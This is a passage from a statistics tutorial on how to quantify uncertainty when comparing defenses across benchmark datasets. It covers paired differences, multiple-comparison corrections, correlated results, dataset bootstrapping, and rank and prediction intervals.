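The benchmark can separate A and B because the interval for their difference is entirely above zero, even though their individual intervals overlap by a full place. The two averages are uncertain mainly because a new collection could contain more or fewer of the datasets that suit both methods. This would move both averages together and leave the difference almost unchanged.

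If *s*_A and *s*_B are the standard errors of the two averages and ρ is their correlation, the standard error of the difference is

$$s_{B-A} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}.$$

In the example, both standard errors are 0.45 and the correlation is 0.88, so the standard error of the difference is 0.22. With no correlation, it would be 0.63. Zhao and colleagues therefore compare models by their paired differences instead of by whether their confidence intervals overlap.

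The standard error of a difference is never larger than *s*_A + *s*_B, so if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, at least when the averages are roughly normal. If they do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warn against reading overlap as a sign of no difference. They plot 83.4% intervals, for which overlap matches a test at the 5% level if the averages are independent and equally precise. A and B are strongly correlated, so matching the test would require 36% intervals. Longjohn and colleagues consider intervals for the differences the more appropriate solution.

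The same program can record differences in robust accuracy, which don't depend on the other defenses in the table.

The ten pairwise differences among five defenses also need a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. Each interval then covers 99.5%, from the 0.25th to the 99.75th percentile. Only 25 of 10,000 resamples lie beyond each end, so 100,000 resamples are better. The corrected interval for A and B runs from 0.00 to 1.00, so it now includes zero.

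Bonferroni's correction is often too strict because it ignores how the differences are related. Resampling can instead provide a common threshold. In each resample, the program measures how many standard errors each difference has moved from its original value and keeps the largest move. The 95th percentile of these largest moves then replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, note that resampled thresholds usually give narrower intervals but require a large enough sample.

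### Why cells are not independent

The 108 cells in a benchmark with 12 datasets and nine threats are not independent, because a defense that does unusually well on a dataset under one threat will often do well on it under the others too.

Suppose each dataset has *J* threats. Let σ² be the variance, across datasets, of a defense's rank under one threat, and let *r* be the correlation between its ranks under two threats on the same dataset. The average over the threats on one dataset has variance

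$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\,r\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{J}\left[1+(J-1)\,r\right].$$

Averaging over *N* independent datasets divides this variance by *N*. Treating all *NJ* cells as independent gives σ²/(*NJ*), which omits the factor 1 + (*J* − 1)*r*. With four threats and a correlation of 0.7, that factor is 3.1, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √3.1 ≈ 1.76. A 95% interval built on it would cover the true average only about 73% of the time.

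The table shows how many times too small the naive standard error is in other cases.

| Results per dataset | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.92 |
| 9 | 1.84 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

Adding threats therefore makes the average rank only slightly more precise. At a correlation of 0.7, going from four threats to nine lowers the true standard error by less than 3%, while doubling the number of datasets lowers it by 29%. Extra threats still help show where a defense fails.

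The dataset bootstrap needs no estimate of *r* because it keeps each dataset's results together, which preserves their correlation in every resample.

Repeated splits of one dataset raise the same problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated how far a model's relative advantage on a dataset persists from one split to another, on a scale where 1 means it persists completely. This estimate, which corresponds to *r* here, was 0.73 for accuracy and 0.41 for a measure of how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies.

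*TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates over 135 tasks, nine splits of each of 15 datasets. With a correlation of 0.73 between results on splits of the same dataset, a standard error that treats the 135 tasks as independent would be 2.6 times too small.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on an earlier version of the same model, describes its intervals as bootstrap intervals over datasets, but its program resampled pairs of a dataset and a split 2,000 times. The two methods should give the same result in its main average-rank comparison, because each of the 274 datasets seems to have had a single fixed split.

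The difference matters for another figure in the report, which shows performance on tables of up to a million rows. Its intervals pool four datasets with three repeats each. Drawing from those 12 results as if they were independent would make the intervals too narrow, by a factor of about 1.6 if the correlation is again 0.73.

Standard errors in published tables of defenses need the same check. Vos and Verwer averaged over 24 cells, from eight datasets at three radii. If they computed their standard errors with the usual formula, the standard deviation over the cells divided by √24, they assumed that the 24 results are independent. If results at different radii on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.7, those standard errors would have to be multiplied by 1.55 to measure how much a method's average would vary with other datasets.

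The same standard errors could be too large for comparing two methods. Much of the spread in robust accuracy arises because some datasets are harder for every method, and that part of the spread cancels in a paired difference. Among the 11 pretrained models in *TabReliBench*, differences between datasets accounted for most of the variation in accuracy, and only about 2% came from models having different strengths on different datasets.

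Datasets can also be related. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs, so a defense tuned on one may do well on the other. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for such families of datasets. The solution is to resample whole families. *TabularMath* (2026), which tests whether models for tabular data can extrapolate calculations, calculates a paired difference for each family of tasks, then resamples the families 20,000 times. One model lost 31.7 points of accuracy on test rows from outside the training distribution, with an interval from 25.9 to 37.7.

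### Test examples, training runs and datasets

The difference between two defenses on a dataset would change somewhat with different test examples, training seeds or train-test splits. It also varies between datasets. The interval should include whichever of these sources of variation are relevant to the claim.

| Claim | What to draw again |
|---|---|
| These trained models differ on these datasets | Test examples within each dataset |
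| These training methods differ on these datasets | Training runs and test examples within each dataset |
| These training methods differ on datasets of this kind | Datasets |

Longjohn and colleagues resample only test examples because they want to compare finished models for deployment. They cite Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) on the variation that comes from training and hyperparameter tuning. A comparison of defenses usually compares methods rather than finished models, so it needs several training runs. To include variation from tuning as well, researchers would have to repeat the whole hyperparameter selection on each new split, as in nested cross-validation.

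When every dataset has the same weight, most of the noise from test examples can come from the smallest test set. In an example by Longjohn and colleagues, two models are tested on three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. On the smallest task, model B answers 57.5% of the questions correctly and model A answers 50%. They tie at 50% on the other two. B leads by 2.5 points on average, but the bootstrap interval runs from about −1 to 6 points, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 200-question task.

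Their alternative, a Bayesian model, gives an interval that excludes zero. But it assumes from the start that B's accuracy is near 52.5% and A's is near 50%, and this assumption counts as much as about 4,000 answers per model on each task. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what the analyst already believed.

To see how the sources of variation combine, suppose the true difference in robust accuracy between two defenses varies across datasets with a standard deviation of 4 points. On each dataset, the limited number of test examples adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single training run adds 1.5 points, or 0.87 after averaging three runs. With ten datasets, the standard error of the average difference is

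$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 2^2 + 0.87^2}{10}} = 1.44.$$

Removing all noise within datasets would lower this only to 1.26 points, while testing on 20 datasets would lower it to 1.02. Real benchmarks can show a similar pattern. *TabularMath* reports that sampling test questions within a family contributes only a small part of the uncertainty. In *TabReliBench*, after averaging five splits, about 93% of the variation in the models' relative accuracy across datasets persisted from split to split.

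A dataset bootstrap reflects all three terms in the formula, although it resamples only datasets. Noise from test examples and training runs increases the spread of the observed differences, and the bootstrap includes that extra spread. Zhao and colleagues describe their intervals as covering variation over datasets and not over new splits. This is correct in that the program never draws a new split, but noise from the splits still widens the interval.

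For a claim about new datasets, drawing only datasets is more accurate than also drawing training runs within each dataset and then test examples, because the nested method counts the noise within datasets twice. In the example, nesting would raise the standard error from 1.44 to about 1.60 points, which is a small error on the cautious side.

Nesting is useful when the claim concerns only the datasets tested. The program then keeps every dataset, draws training runs within each one, and draws test examples for each run. It should draw the same examples for all defenses and threats to keep the comparison paired. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.69 points. Comparing this with 1.44 shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of datasets.

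### Rank intervals for a single dataset

Readers may also want to know how certain a defense's place is on one particular dataset. Neuhof and Benjamini construct an interval for this by testing each pair of models on the same examples or cross-validation folds, with Holm's correction. With 1 as the best rank, a defense's interval among *k* defenses is

$$\left[\,1 + \#\{\text{significantly better}\},\ \ k - \#\{\text{significantly worse}\}\,\right].$$

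If one of five defenses is significantly better than C and one is significantly worse, C's interval runs from 2 to 4. Such intervals can show that a dataset hardly separates the models. Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to 15 language models on a benchmark with 57 subjects. The models fell into clear groups in high-school macroeconomics, but their intervals overlapped almost completely in abstract algebra.

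They compared this method with a bootstrap in simulations of 10 or 30 models. The bootstrap drew examples or folds within one dataset, ranked the models each time, and took percentiles of the ranks. When all the models had different true scores, its intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time. When some true scores were tied, the bootstrap's coverage fell to 66%, averaged over nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 98%, while their own method still reached 98%.

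When models tie, the interval for a rank can be too narrow. If ten models are equally good, each could rightly hold any rank from 1 to 10, but chance puts one of them first in the observed data. The resamples are drawn from that data, so most of them keep that model near the top, and its interval rarely reaches 10.

Adding observations within the dataset barely improved coverage. In the simulations with 30 uncorrelated models, nominal 95% intervals had about 57% coverage with 10 observations per model and at most 58% with 200.

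These results don't show that the dataset bootstrap fails for average ranks, because an average rank is an ordinary mean over datasets and shifts only slightly after a tiny change in the data. But a defense's place in the final order can jump by several positions after such a change, so researchers should be wary of bootstrapping that place directly, for example to claim that a defense comes first with 95% confidence. The corrected intervals for pairwise differences are a better basis for such a claim.

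### An interval for the next dataset

An interval for an average rank doesn't predict how a defense will rank on one new dataset. In the worked example, the interval for A's average rank runs from 1.83 to 3.50, but A ranked first or second on half of the datasets and fourth or fifth on the other half.

For someone who has to protect one new system, a prediction interval is more relevant. Neuhof and Benjamini build one from the rank intervals of the individual datasets. They sort the lower ends of these intervals and cut off a small share of the most extreme ones, then do the same with the upper ends. Suppose the intervals for single datasets have an error rate of α₁, and the cuts remove α₂/2 at each end. If the new dataset comes from the same distribution as the others, the prediction interval contains its true rank with probability at least

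$$1 - \alpha_1 - \alpha_2.$$

With *N* datasets, α₂ must be at least 2/(*N* + 1). An error rate of 5% from this step alone needs at least 39 datasets. With the 12 datasets in the example, the smallest possible α₂ is about 15%. If we treat the observed ranks in the example as certain, A's prediction interval runs from 1 to 5, which covers every possible rank, but the guarantee is only 85%.

More datasets narrow the interval for an average, but they don't make a defense's rank vary less between datasets. In one of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ten models, prediction intervals covered an average of 46% of the possible range with 20 datasets and 45% with 60. An interval for an average would have narrowed by about 42%.

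Neuhof and Benjamini also applied the method to 44 models on 51 tabular datasets. They set α₁ to 5% and α₂ to 50%, so the intervals guarantee only 45% coverage. Such intervals can describe a model's typical range, but the model's result on a new dataset could fall outside them more than half the time, so a security decision needs much higher guaranteed coverage.

Two models in that comparison had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. CatBoost, a tree-based method, had wide intervals on most datasets, so its rank was often unclear. RealMLP, a neural network, had a clear rank on some datasets and an unclear one on others. Publishing the intervals for each dataset lets readers see such differences.

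### Few datasets, chosen datasets and weak attacks

Percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few datasets. The resamples vary slightly less than they should, and the percentiles make no allowance for estimating the spread from so little data. If differences between two defenses follow a normal distribution across datasets, a nominal 95% interval has approximately this coverage:

| Number of datasets | Actual coverage |
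|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 40 | 94% |

For normal data, a standard *t*-interval corrects the percentile interval's excessive narrowness. It is about 58% wider with five datasets and 22% wider with ten. With four datasets, the bootstrap can draw just 35 different combinations of datasets, so its percentiles are very coarse.

Resampling the datasets gives the most misleading interval when one defense wins on all of them. If A beats B on all ten datasets, every resample gives A an average rank of 1, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. An exact 95% binomial interval for A's share of wins avoids this false certainty. It runs from 69% to 100%, so the ten wins are compatible with A winning on only 69% of all such datasets.

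The bootstrap also treats the tested datasets as a random sample, which benchmark datasets rarely are. Researchers pick them because they are public, popular or easy to use. According to Prior Labs, the TabArena benchmark for tabular models uses 51 datasets selected from 1,053 to represent real-world data. When Zhao and colleagues added datasets from a public repository to the same 51, mostly the same models ranked highest, but several of them changed places.

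Zhao and colleagues suggest that some models may have been fitted too closely to TabArena, though differences in datasets and test procedures could also explain the changes. An interval calculated from one benchmark doesn't cover either possibility. For defenses, the risk of fitting a benchmark too closely is greatest when researchers developed the methods on most of its datasets.

Resampling datasets can't correct for a weak attack either. A defense that masks its gradients on every dataset may rank first on all of them and so have an interval of zero width.
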